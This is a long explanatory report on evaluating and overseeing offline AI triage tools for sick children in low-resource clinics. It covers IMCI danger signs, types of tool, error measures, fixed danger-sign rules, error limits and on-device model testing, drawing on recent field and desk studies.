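# Overseeing offline AI triage tools in low-resource clinics

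## Offline triage tools and why their errors stay hidden

An offline triage tool is software on a phone or tablet that works without an internet connection and helps a health worker sort patients by urgency, including deciding whom to refer to a hospital. In a typical case, a mother brings a two-year-old with three days of fever to a rural health centre. The nearest doctor works at the district hospital, and there is no phone signal. A nurse enters the child's age, temperature and symptoms on a tablet, which shows either a treatment to give at home or advice to refer at once. The nurse can follow or overrule this advice. The mother and child then leave, and the clinic usually hears nothing more about them.

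Much of the primary care in low-resource settings is provided without doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in OECD countries, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In Kenya, patients often see a clinical officer, who holds a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and may have nobody senior to ask. In Rwandan health centres, nurses see the children. Community health workers treat common illnesses in the villages. Rwanda has more than 60,000 of them, and about 70% of their cases are malaria, according to *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026). The care given in these short visits matters because, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the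 health system.

The nurse does have a guideline, the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), which WHO and UNICEF introduced in the mid-1990s and more than 100 countries have adopted. First-level clinics often have no laboratory or X-ray, so IMCI starts from what a health worker can ask, see and count. For a child between two months and five years old, the nurse first checks for general danger signs, which call for urgent referral whatever the diagnosis. A national chart booklet, *Integrated Management of Neonatal & Childhood Illness*, lists them: the child cannot drink or breastfeed, vomits everything, has had convulsions, is lethargic or unconscious, or is convulsing now. Any one of them puts the child in the class "very severe disease". If a community health worker finds fever together with such a sign, WHO and UNICEF's *Caring for Sick Child in the Community* (2014) advises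 giving a rectal dose of the malaria drug artesunate and helping with the journey to a health facility.

In usual care, staff skip many of these checks. *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI* reports that observed health workers in Burkina Faso completed 18% of the danger-sign tasks before a digital tool was introduced. In Nairobi's Kibra settlement, providers asked about convulsions in 28% of observed visits and counted breaths in 36% (*Enhancing quality of health care delivered to under 5 children*). *Adherence to integrated management of childhood illness (IMCI) guidelines* reports that community health workers in Kano, Nigeria, who had only paper booklets, counted breaths in about 9% of cases. The lowest figures come from Somalia, where no child got a complete danger-sign check and only 1.3% were asked even one of the questions (*Impact of digital clinical decision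 support on quality of care*). All of these are baseline figures from projects that aimed to raise them, so the sites may be worse than average. But a triage tool would add to or replace this care, so a fair test has to compare the tool with it rather than with the written guideline.

### Three kinds of tool

A rule-based algorithm, usually called a clinical decision support algorithm (CDSA) in trial reports, is a digital decision tree that clinicians write from guidelines. Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) tested one of the larger examples, ePOCT+, in 32 Rwandan health centres, as reported in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*. With the feverish child, the nurse works through a fixed sequence of screens, starting with history, examination and a blood oxygen reading from a pulse oximeter. Depending on the entries,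 the app may call for further tests, such as for malaria, haemoglobin or C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. It then proposes diagnoses and matching treatments from national guidelines, which the nurse accepts or overrides. The same entries always produce the same advice, and a clinician can trace that advice to a written rule, but a faulty rule produces the same error in every clinic that uses it.

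Instead of writing out a decision tree, developers fit a statistical classifier to the records of past patients with known outcomes. The fitting sets how much weight each measurement carries. For the same child, the software would combine age, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level into one number, such as a 6% risk of needing hospital care within a week, and compare it with a threshold. The child would go to hospital if the threshold were 5% but home if it were 10%. Most classifiers that have reached low-resource settings do something narrower. Cullinan reported that mobile clinics for Sudanese refugees in Chad use AI to interpret tuberculosis screening because there are no radiologists there. Medic, an organisation that makes open-source software for community health workers, is adding a tool that helps them read malaria rapid tests in Kenya and Uganda. Each tool supplies one finding,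 and a health worker must still decide how urgent the case is.

An on-device language model is a small text-generating AI model that runs on the phone or tablet itself. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, describes one for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar:

1. The nurse types a question, and a small model turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The app compares those numbers with 63,650 stored passages from 87 guideline documents and picks the three closest.
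3. A larger model, with about four billion parameters, receives the question and the three passages and writes an answer with citations.

MAM-AI covers mothers and newborns, so a tool for the two-year-old would need the same design with child-health guidelines. The nurse might type "two years old, fever for three days, vomits everything, malaria test negative" and get back a paragraph with no score or threshold. Only the wording conveys the urgency, and it can change when the same facts are entered in a different order or language.

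The developer's instructions to the model also change its advice. With Ren's first set of instructions, the model fell back on "see a doctor" for about a third of questions. The rewritten set requires concrete first-line treatment before any advice to refer, and the fallback answers dropped to 3%. This is mostly an improvement for MAM-AI, which answers clinical questions and does not rate urgency. In a triage tool, the same change could delay the referral of a child who should go to hospital immediately, and only testing the tool on such cases would reveal the delay.

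*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) presents a hybrid system in which a language model only extracts symptoms from what the patient writes, and a rule engine that clinicians can edit makes the emergency decision. If the feverish child's mother wrote "he brings everything back up", the model would extract the danger sign "vomits everything", and the rules would decide whether this was an emergency. The extraction step is the clear weak point, because a symptom that the model misses never reaches the rules.

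### What a lost connection changes

MAM-AI works fully offline after a one-time setup. Questions never leave the device, which protects patients' privacy but also means supervisors cannot review them unless someone collects the tablets.

Other tools give their advice offline and synchronise later. The ePOCT+ app worked without a connection but needed one from time to time to send cases to the study database and receive new versions of the algorithm. The Nigerian maternal-health assistant that Okenla, John and colleagues built in *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) similarly answers on an Android phone with 6 GB of memory and synchronises when it reconnects. Both count as offline tools because their advice needs no signal. An app's telemetry, the data on use and results that it sends back automatically, may arrive weeks late. It holds only what the health worker entered and what the tool advised,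 unless somebody adds the outcome.

A cloud tool runs its model on a distant server and gives no advice when the connection drops, so the clinical officer can see that it has failed. Its records are also kept in one place, which makes oversight easier. Agweyu and colleagues tested a language model inside a cloud-based record system in 16 Kenyan clinics, and an expert panel could review 1,000 outputs that had carried the most serious alert, which would be impossible if the outputs were on tablets that had never synchronised.

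### Counting the errors

Evaluators score each of these tools by comparing its advice with a reference standard, the best available judgement of the patient's true condition. In a hypothetical example, a tool assesses 1,000 sick children, of whom 20 are seriously ill.

| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advises referral | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Tool advises home care | 4 | 882 | 886 |
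| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill children the tool identifies, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other children it correctly advises to stay home, here 882 of 980, or 90%. The four seriously ill children it advised to stay home are cases of under-triage, meaning the tool rated them as less urgent than they were. The 98 needless referrals are over-triage.

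Predictive values measure how often the tool's advice is right. Of the 114 children it would refer to hospital, 16 need to go, so the positive predictive value is 14%. Of the 886 it would send home, 882 are fine, so the negative predictive value is 99.5%. Both values depend heavily on how common serious illness is. In a hospital emergency room where 200 of 1,000 children are seriously ill, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 67%. Accuracy figures from a hospital are therefore a poor guide to how often a village nurse will find a referral justified.

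Overall accuracy is the least useful measure, because it is 89.8% for this tool and would be 98% for a tool that sent every child home. The negative predictive value can mislead in a similar way. A nurse who always follows the advice to send a child home will be wrong about once in 220 times, and that child may live a long walk from the clinic.

### Why the missed child stays out of sight

The four missed children go home. Some recover anyway. Others get worse, and their families take them to a pharmacy, another clinic or the hospital, or they die at home. Few return to the same clinic. Kulinkina and colleagues found that when nurses in Rwanda had recommended a return visit, between 4% and 7% of caregivers reported making one. A nurse who assumes that the children who don't return have recovered has no way to notice the mistake.

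The Rwandan team, whose tool was rule-based, could look for such children only because it paid five people to phone caregivers about a week after the visit. It counted children who were in hospital from the second day onward although no nurse had referred them, which is about as close as a primary care study gets to observing under-triage. Even so, the team lost track of 30% of patients, and more of them in the group of clinics where fewer families had a phone. Community health workers visited some of the families that callers could not reach, but they reported so many fewer treatment failures than the callers did that the researchers doubted the data and excluded them. For routine use after the trial, the team removed the follow-up call.

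Correct referrals often go unconfirmed as well. Referral completion, the share of referred patients who reach the hospital, was between 9% and 14% in the Rwandan study. The true share may be higher, because "referral" there included overnight observation in the health centre itself, and the researchers had to match the nurse's entry with the caregiver's later account. If the figure is roughly right, only one or two of the 16 correctly referred children in the table would reach the hospital, or a few more if the sickest are likelier to go. Their diagnoses help to judge the tool only if the hospital reports them to the clinic.

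Often there is no firm diagnosis to send. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* points out that confirmatory tests are scarce in these settings and that clinicians rely heavily on their own experience. Evaluators are then tempted to use the health worker's opinion as the reference standard. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* that an AI system for fever surveillance in four Ugandan districts agreed closely with the judgements of village health workers. High agreement is reassuring if the workers are usually right, but where they skip danger signs as often as observers saw in Kano or Somalia, a tool could agree with them perfectly and miss the same children.

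Even when data do come back from a clinic, they can make the tool look better than it is. In Kano, observers saw health workers check for respiratory distress in 81% of visits with a rule-based tool, while the tool's own records showed the check in 100%. Either the observers missed some checks or some workers filled in the field without counting breaths, and a supervisor who had only the tool's records would see no problem. Records can also be missing for some patients. Rwandan clinicians completed the app's record in about 70% of consultations, and the other 30% may not have been similar patients, because a nurse may well stop using the tablet when a child looks very sick.

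Danger signs are rare, which makes these errors harder to detect. In the Burkina Faso trial, researchers observed more than 2,700 consultations but could score the recognition of danger signs for only 24 children in the baseline round, 25 in the comparison districts and 16 in the districts with the tool. A single clinic might need years to see that many such children, and its staff would have changed by then.

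The little feedback clinics get is also skewed toward needless referrals. A family referred needlessly loses a day and a bus fare, and may come back and complain. A missed case rarely leads to a complaint at the clinic or to anything else that connects it to the tool. Staff who judge the tool by this feedback will tend to think it refers too often, and may ask its developers to make it refer less.

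### Where things stand in late 2026

Rule-based tools have by far the most evidence from live care, including the Rwandan study with almost 60,000 consultations. This evidence mainly covers the quality of assessment and the use of antibiotics, and even there the gains vary. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* reports that providers in Tanzania assessed 46% of the major IMCI symptoms and signs with such a tool and 26% without it, so more than half went unexamined even with the tool.

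The main evidence on cloud language models in this kind of care is the Kenyan trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and found no significant difference in treatment failure. The model it tested is now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The harder problem for triage is that the trial recorded only 33 hospital admissions and deaths, too few to show whether the tool made rare, severe outcomes more or less common.

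Offline AI tools have almost no comparable evidence. Ren calls MAM-AI a research prototype, and a planned field test could not go ahead, so there are no data from clinical use. Okenla and colleagues report benchmark scores, clinicians' ratings of the answers and timings on a phone, but their evaluation involved no patients. *Aletheia* (2026) describes an offline diagnostic assistant that runs on a laptop, for health workers in Uganda. Its accuracy figures come from ten cases, and a prospective study is still to come. This work is recent and some of it is careful, but none of it shows what happens to patients after a health worker follows the advice.

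Studies of AI in better-equipped primary care do not fill the gap. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, searched for studies published from 2011 to 2025 in which clinicians used AI tools on real patients. They kept rule-based tools separate and found ten studies. These covered topics including melanoma, dementia, glaucoma, and back and joint pain, but none examined the triage of acutely ill patients. Neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit, and the studies rarely set out to measure harms such as false reassurance.

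Deployment is outpacing this evidence. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million pilot that aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and their communities by 2028. It starts in Rwanda, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria to follow. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) cites a shortfall of 5.6 million health workers in sub-Saharan Africa as the reason for the pilot. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in September the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers.

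OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether the Horizon 1000 tools will run offline. Rwanda says it has extended internet access to about 97% of its population, so cloud tools may work in many of its clinics. It is much less certain that they would work elsewhere. When the programme was announced at Davos, Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, warned that many African primary care facilities have no internet connection and that some have no power.

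## Setting the tool's task and the errors it may make

A clinic rarely learns which children its tool missed. Whoever commissions the tool, usually a health ministry or the programme that will run it, therefore has to decide before any test what the tool is for and how often it may fail. If they wait for the results, they will be tempted to accept whatever the tool scored.

### Patients, decisions and measurements

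The patients' age matters most, because danger signs and normal vital signs change with it. Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues (2023) describe in *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite* how they set the scope of ePOCT+, the rule-based algorithm that nurses later used in the Rwandan trial. The group's earlier tools covered children from two months to five years. For ePOCT+ they added infants under two months, who face the highest risk of death, and in some countries children up to 15, partly so that nurses would not have to switch tools between patients. They also added illnesses, because clinicians were frustrated with tools that could not lead them to the patient's condition. They chose illnesses based on how common and how dangerous each one was, and on whether a health centre could diagnose and manage it.

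Each added patient group needs its own evidence. Gleeson, Blumel and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning neonatal sepsis triage diagnostics with WHO target product profiles* that, in a six-country study of newborns, the presence of any one of 12 signs predicted severe illness in the first week of life with 87% sensitivity and 74% specificity. A developer cannot use those figures to judge how accurate the signs would be in two-year-olds.

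The tool's output also needs limits. Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural Uganda* describes EaseHealth, an on-device language model that lists red flags and suggested checks but deliberately gives no drug doses. *MATRI* (2026) describes an online assistant for maternal health in India that answers routine questions and directs users with worrying symptoms to same-day or emergency care, but does not diagnose. A triage tool's output can be even narrower. For the feverish two-year-old, the tool has to choose between urgent referral, treatment at the clinic and care at home, and a diagnosis is useful only if it changes that choice.

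The tool should use only measurements that its users can take reliably. Tan and colleagues surveyed Tanzanian health workers and watched consultations, and left out capillary refill time (how fast colour returns to pressed skin), cool hands and feet, and a weak, fast pulse. Such signs can still predict severe illness when trained staff check them. Chandna, Koshiaris and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting referral need for febrile children in low-resource community settings*, studied 3,405 feverish children at seven hospitals in South and Southeast Asia. In the data they used to build their models, 28% of the children who died or needed organ support within two days had slow capillary refill, compared with 6% of the others. A developer who fits a classifier to hospital data will be drawn to such signs and has to ask whether a village health worker could measure them.

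Pulse oximetry is a harder choice. In the same study, adding it to a statistical model of simple clinical measurements raised sensitivity from 74.7% to 88.9%, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 98%. Oximeters cost money, need probes that fit small fingers, can be less accurate on darker skin and work badly on a crying child. Even in the study, 60 of the 133 severely ill children had no study reading on room air, and routine records filled only some of the gaps. A tool that depends on oximetry therefore needs a written rule for missing readings, which must never be treated as normal.

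### When the tool must decline

Reasons to withhold a rating include missing measurements, a patient outside the age range, a complaint the tool does not cover, and a language in which nobody has tested it. Ren's team withdrew an English and Swahili version of the MAM-AI instructions for that last reason.

When a tool refuses to rate a patient, it has to give an action, because a nurse may read a blank screen as reassurance. PocketTriage's *Offline WHO IMCI paediatric triage* (2026) describes a small language model that runs on a laptop and rates children from two months to five years old. If the typed text contains adult terms such as "stroke in adult", the software refuses to rate the case and points to an adult emergency protocol. *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program* (Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler default, used with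 a statistical risk score in hospital outpatient departments in Kenya and Uganda. The study excluded patients with trauma or burns, and they were classed as emergencies while the score was in use.

PocketTriage also adds "Escalate to medical officer" whenever the model outputs a confidence below 0.4. This is a weak safeguard because the model generates that number much as it generates the rest of its answer, and there is no reason to think the number tracks how often the model is right until somebody checks it against real cases. In a clinic without a medical officer, the instruction also means referring the patient.

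Ren chose the opposite policy for MAM-AI, whose instructions treat any clinical question, including emergencies, as within scope. This makes sense for a midwife with nobody else to ask, who would soon stop using a tool that kept declining. A triage tool can follow the same reasoning by giving first aid and referral advice even when it withholds the rating. Evaluators should then count every refusal as a referral, because if they drop refused cases from the score, a tool can look more accurate by declining the hard ones.

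### A danger-sign rule the model cannot override

A fixed danger-sign layer, separate from the model, handles decisions that are too important to leave to the model's judgement. The health worker answers a yes-or-no question for each sign, and one "yes" makes the software display "refer urgently" whatever the model has produced. The model may raise a patient's urgency but can never lower it below what the rule requires. Besides the general danger signs, the IMCI list includes signs that belong to particular symptoms. *Managing the Sick Child in the Era of Declining Malaria Transmission* counts eight of these, including a stiff neck with fever, and stridor (a harsh sound on breathing in) with cough. Smart Triage combines its nine-variable score with similar triggers, so one very abnormal vital sign is enough to raise the category.

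The rule protects against a known weakness of language models. According to *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' triage advice with physicians' advice, even strong models miss needed care, recommend unnecessary care, and change their advice when the wording varies in clinically irrelevant ways.

Noora Health, the non-profit behind the hybrid system for mothers and newborns in India, measured how much rules help a language model catch emergencies. Its tool works online and reads patients' WhatsApp messages for nurses. In the first version, the model had a flat list of danger signs and caught 56.5% of the emergencies in a test set of 427 messages. With the clinicians' full decision tree, written out as 231 rules, the same model caught 83.7%. When a rule engine made the final decision instead, the system caught 81.0%, a statistically indistinguishable result. Most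 of the gain came from writing down what the clinicians knew. The separate engine mainly made errors traceable, and clinicians have since added 48 rules without retesting the model.

Rules can also make a tool worse. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two versions of an emergency triage tool for patients. One version replaces the language model's urgency rating with a statistical model and rule-structured questions. That version's output was more standardised, but it performed worse clinically.

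Even a well-written rule cannot act on a sign that nobody looked for or that somebody entered wrongly. In *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*, health workers with a rule-based tool recognised 12 of the 16 children who had a danger sign. Rules can also miss signs that are worded differently in free text. PocketTriage's safety layer looks for phrases such as "chest indrawing" and "unable to drink", but its own demonstration case reads "Chest is sucking in" and "refusing to drink". The model rated that child correctly by itself. If it had not, a layer that matched only the listed phrases would not have caught the error.

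The rule's conditions can be too narrow. Noora Health's system correctly extracted severe hypertension from a pregnant woman's message but raised no alarm because the rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk.

The largest gap is severe illness without a danger sign. In the study by Chandna and colleagues, WHO's danger signs identified 55.5% of the severely ill children. *Community health workers identify children requiring health center admission in Northern Uganda* (Ebbs, Denish and colleagues, 2025) found that only 62 (14%) of the 442 children whom a health centre kept for more than a day had shown a danger sign. Many of the admitted children were probably never in danger, since the centre admitted 69% of all the children in the study. But both studies suggest that a tool that used only the danger-sign rule would miss a large share of sick children.

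The rule could also produce many referrals. *Hypoxemia, hypoglycemia and IMCI danger signs in pediatric outpatients in Malawi* reports at least one danger sign in 28.8% of 2,943 children. Ministries may well accept the referrals for convulsions and unconsciousness, but they should know how many to expect before they make the rule impossible to override.

### What extra referrals cost

Making a tool more cautious after it misses cases may or may not help, depending on what families do with its advice. In an illustrative example, 100 of 10,000 sick children are severely ill, and a ministry is choosing between two settings of the tool.

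| | 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 85% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, referred | 90 | 95 |
| Severely ill, missed | 10 | 5 |
| Referred needlessly | 495 | 1,485 |
| Assumed referral completion | 30% | 20% |
| Severely ill children who reach hospital | 27 | 19 |
| All children who reach hospital | about 176 | 316 |

The cautious setting halves the number of severely ill children the tool misses, but it refers 990 more families to hospital unnecessarily. If referral completion falls from 30% to 20%, because families stop believing the advice or cannot pay for another trip, fewer severely ill children reach hospital, and those who do wait in a queue almost twice as long. The cautious setting gets more severely ill children to hospital only if completion stays above about 28%. Even at 30%, the gain is one or two children.

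The fall in completion is an assumption, and so is applying it equally to mildly and severely ill children. If only the families of mildly ill children stopped going, the cautious setting would still be better. Completion also varies widely between places. It was far lower in Rwanda than in the Ugandan study, where families lived close to the clinic, had agreed in advance to travel, and nearly all arrived. A ministry should therefore get a local estimate of completion before choosing the setting.

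Better measurements can ease the trade-off between missed cases and needless referrals, which adjusting the threshold alone cannot do. Chandna and colleagues estimated that 0.34% of feverish children become severely ill. Their figures imply that, among 10,000 such children, using WHO's danger signs would find 19 of 34 severe cases and lead to about 1,730 needless referrals. Using their model without oximetry would find 25 and lead to about 90 needless referrals. The evidence comes from children who had reached a hospital, and the test data contained only 36 severe cases, so the real difference between the two methods may be smaller.

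### Writing the error limit

An error limit should name the patients, the outcome that counts as severe, the largest acceptable share of misses, the largest acceptable number of referrals and what happens if the tool exceeds either. For a childhood fever tool it might read as follows:

- Among children aged 2 to 59 months who die or need organ support within two days, the tool advises urgent referral for at least 90%, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 80%.
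- The tool refers no more than 6% of all children.
- If a recorded danger sign ever fails to produce referral advice, use of the tool stops until the developers have found and fixed the fault.

The last item is a software requirement with no exceptions, because developers can test every combination of danger-sign answers. The other items require judgement under uncertainty, so some errors are unavoidable.

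WHO has written a limit of this kind for tests that detect sepsis in newborns. Gleeson and colleagues report its minimum as 90% sensitivity, with 70% specificity outside hospitals. Their review also shows why the limit should apply to the lower end of the interval. One blood marker, sTREM-1, had a pooled sensitivity of 93%, but the interval extended down to 79%. The specificity figure does not carry over to general triage, because WHO intends the test for infants who already look unwell. Among the 10,000 children in the example above, 70% specificity would mean 2,970 needless referrals.

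Averages across sites can hide a failure. At one fixed threshold, Smart Triage identified 93% of the children who needed admission at one Kenyan hospital and 81% at another, for a combined 89%, according to *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*. If the required minimum were 90%, the tool would pass at the first hospital and fail at the second. Averages can also hide failures in particular groups of patients. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, suggest setting a maximum gap in sensitivity between groups, for example five percentage points, and reviewing the model whenever the gap is larger.

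### How much a clean test proves

Developers often report that a tool made no mistakes, but the strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on the number of cases. If a tool misses a share *m* of severe cases, the chance that it gets *n* of them all right is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A tool that misses 1% would get all of 300 severe cases right about 4.9% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. If a tool misses none of 300 severe cases, its miss rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. For more than about 30 severe cases, this upper limit is nearly equal to three divided by the number of cases.

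| Severe cases, none missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

PocketTriage advertises "4/4 PASS" on scenarios from the IMCI chart booklet, but that result is compatible with a tool that is right only about half the time. It is even weaker evidence about missed emergencies, because only one of the four scenarios called for urgent referral. *Aletheia* more carefully reports a confidence interval with its result. The correct diagnosis was among the tool's top three suggestions in all ten test cases, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

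The calculation assumes independent cases that resemble the clinic's patients, so 300 rewordings of one textbook pneumonia case would not qualify. It also assumes that nobody adjusted the tool after seeing the test cases. To support a 5% limit, evaluators need 59 severe cases if the tool misses none and 93 if it misses one. They should fix the number in advance instead of adding cases until the result looks good. If 1% of children are severely ill, evaluators must follow about 30,000 children to find 300 severe cases, so the size of an accuracy study needs separate planning.

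### Matching a good clinician or beating current care

A 90% limit depends on a standard of comparison, and people disagree about which one is fair. Usual care is often poor, so a tool that falls well short of a good paediatrician could still save lives. *Aletheia* makes this case for Uganda, which has one physician for every 25,000 people, and describes an offline assistant as a force multiplier for existing health workers. On this view, requiring specialist-level accuracy protects nobody, because no specialist will be there to see the children, and those a delayed tool might have helped will keep dying. Trials of rule-based tools mostly follow the same logic. Kulinkina and colleagues, for example, compared ePOCT+ with routine practice.

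One objection is that a faulty tool can repeat its mistakes across many clinics, while a tired nurse's mistakes stay in one. Another is that where existing triage is poor, a tool can improve on it without being good, and may then discourage spending on training or staff. Alamoudi and colleagues, writing mainly about British general practice, want real-world safety evidence before AI triage spreads. They cite a review of 22 studies, none of which had tested the technology on real patients in routine primary care.

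Usual care is also hard to define. Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, gave IMCI refresher training to every group in their trial in India and Tanzania, including the one that received no new tools. This made the comparison fairer, but it also made the control clinics better than ordinary ones. Other evaluators use clinicians' decisions as the standard. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a language model in Kenyan clinics whose triage advice agreed with clinicians' decisions and national guidelines in 89% of routine cases and 76% of complex ones. Disagreement counts in the tool's favour when the clinician was wrong, but agreement rates don't show how often that happened.

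A third comparison is with the best tool already available. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* tested whether a new rule-based algorithm for Tanzanian children was no worse than an older, validated one. A ministry choosing between a language model and an existing rule-based tool needs this comparison, because the language model could beat unaided care without improving on the existing tool.

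On balance, it is better to hold the tool to an absolute standard wherever a fixed rule can meet it, and to compare it with usual care for everything else. No clinic should have to accept a tool that ignores a recorded convulsion just because nurses sometimes do. For a child with no danger sign, nobody has shown that a good clinician's accuracy is achievable using only what a village health worker can measure, and requiring it would in effect ban such tools. The comparison should count missed severe cases separately, though, because usual care can be good at catching them. The community health workers in the study by Ebbs and colleagues referred every child who had no injury. This practice makes families travel a great deal, but it leaves almost no child at home by mistake. A tool that halved those journeys could easily miss children whom the old practice would have referred.

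## Testing the exact version on the device

An error limit applies to one version of a tool, meaning the exact combination of model, prompt, thresholds, guideline files, software and device type. A rule-based algorithm gives the same advice on any device that runs it correctly, so its developers can do most of the checking on an office computer. On-device language models need more care. Developers often quote the score of a larger model from the same family running on a server, which poorly predicts the quality of the advice a nurse will read on a cheap phone.

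Desk tests, which use written cases instead of patients, can show how large the difference is. In June 2026, Ren reported unusually thorough desk tests of MAM-AI, the question-answering assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. MAM-AI does not rate urgency, but a triage tool would need much the same tests. Okenla and colleagues list Ren's report as withdrawn from the site where Ren posted it and give no reason, so its figures warrant some caution.

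### Why a server score does not carry over

The phone usually runs a much smaller model. Ren gave models of several sizes the same vignettes, short written patient cases from Kenya. An AI grader marked 26% of answers as harmful for a model with two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 16% for MAM-AI's four-billion-parameter model, and 6% to 9% for models with 26 to 33 billion.

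Developers then compress the model to fit the phone's memory. They do this by quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits and so rounds it more coarsely. Quantisation shrank the model in *Aletheia*, the Ugandan diagnostic assistant, from 6.18 GB to 1.93 GB.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights can change its answers, but it made little difference to how often MAM-AI's answers were harmful. Ren compared copies of the model stored at 4, 8 and 16 bits, and the grader marked 16.4%, 15.7% and 15.4% of their answers as harmful. Most of the loss in moving from a server to a phone therefore came from using a smaller model. Compression may degrade other models more, and an average could hide a loss confined to rare emergencies. The simplest safeguard is to score the compressed file that users will install, as Aletheia's developers did.

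### Choosing a version and freezing it

Ren tested two candidate models of about the same size, Gemma 4 and Gemma 3n, each with the original instructions and with a rewritten set. Both models received MAM-AI's usual three guideline passages. The table shows the results on 312 Kenyan vignettes, with a 397-billion-parameter server model for comparison. "Key facts" is the average share of the reference answer's facts that the model supplied, and a "dangerous" answer is one that would harm a patient if followed.

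| Model and instructions | "See a doctor" only | Key facts | Potentially harmful | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 32.7% | 14% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4, rewritten (chosen) | 3.2% | 28% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 3n, original | 1.9% | 30% | 24.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n, rewritten | 0.6% | 35% | 31.4% | 11 |
| Server model, rewritten | 0.0% | 42% | 12.5% | 0 |

Ren rejected Gemma 3n, although it was the more helpful model. Its errors included a syphilis dose about ten times too low and a recommendation of ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, in whom the drug can lead to brain damage. A second AI model re-examined the flagged answers. Gemma 3n had 11 with the rewritten instructions, and the second model upheld the flags on about ten. It judged Gemma 4's only flagged answer to be correct first aid for choking. Ren is not a clinician and could not confirm these judgements.

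A separate test of faithfulness supported the choice. Ren gave each model the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions and counted the answers that contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims. These errors appeared in 2.6% to 3.6% of Gemma 4's answers, depending on the instructions, and in 6.3% to 6.7% of Gemma 3n's. Gemma 4 was about as faithful as the server model.

The rewritten instructions reduced Gemma 4's "see a doctor" replies and doubled the number of key facts in its answers, but they also led to a few more potentially harmful answers. With Gemma 3n, the same instructions increased the number of dangerous answers from four to 11. A prompt that is safe with one model therefore needs to be tested again with another. In triage, "see a doctor" is sometimes the right answer, so testers have to score urgent and mild cases separately. Otherwise, an improvement in one group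 can hide a loss in the other.

The guideline files also affect the answers, sometimes for the worse. The chosen model supplied 28% of the key facts with passages from the files and 33% without them. Ren kept the passages because a nurse can check a cited source. The wording of a question also affects which passages the app finds. When Ren asked about a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the app found a treatment section and named specific drugs. When Ren used the medical term for the same woman's condition, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the app found a definition and a student exercise, and gave a vague answer.

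Okenla and colleagues found similarly mixed results with the maternal-health assistant that the Nigerian organisation HelpMum built for Android phones. They compared 74 answers written with local passages to answers written without them. The passages improved 11 answers and made four worse, 52 were comparable, and in seven the cause of a lower rating was unclear. In one of the four, the assistant still advised a woman with swelling, headache and rapid weight gain to seek urgent care, but added irrelevant advice about itching.

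Further training can also improve a model or make it worse. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) trained one model on more than 36,000 question-and-answer pairs about maternal health and another on 9,000 about vaccination. Two Nigerian physicians then rated answers to 200 questions. The effect of training differed between the two topics, and the researchers concluded that training on poor data can make a model worse.

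Developers should freeze the chosen version before the main test by recording the model file, prompt, guideline files, settings, app version and device type. Anyone can later confirm that a clinic's tablet holds the same file by comparing its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the developers change any part after seeing the results, they have to restart the test with cases they have not seen.

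### Building local cases

Ready-made question sets are large but poorly suited to testing triage tools. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, assembled 25,949 questions on maternal, newborn, child and reproductive health from seven expert-written sources. Most are multiple choice, whereas a nurse assessing a feverish child has no list of options to choose from.

Two projects collected their test questions from frontline workers. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. The workers learned to describe a patient's situation and background, their assessment, and what they had done or recommended. Over three weeks they recorded cases in Kinyarwanda on a phone app. Nurses screened 7,143 recordings and kept 5,609, and linguists corrected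 the machine transcripts and translations while listening to the audio. The nurses earned about $0.48 per case and the linguists about $1.13, so a national programme could afford to build a similar set of questions.

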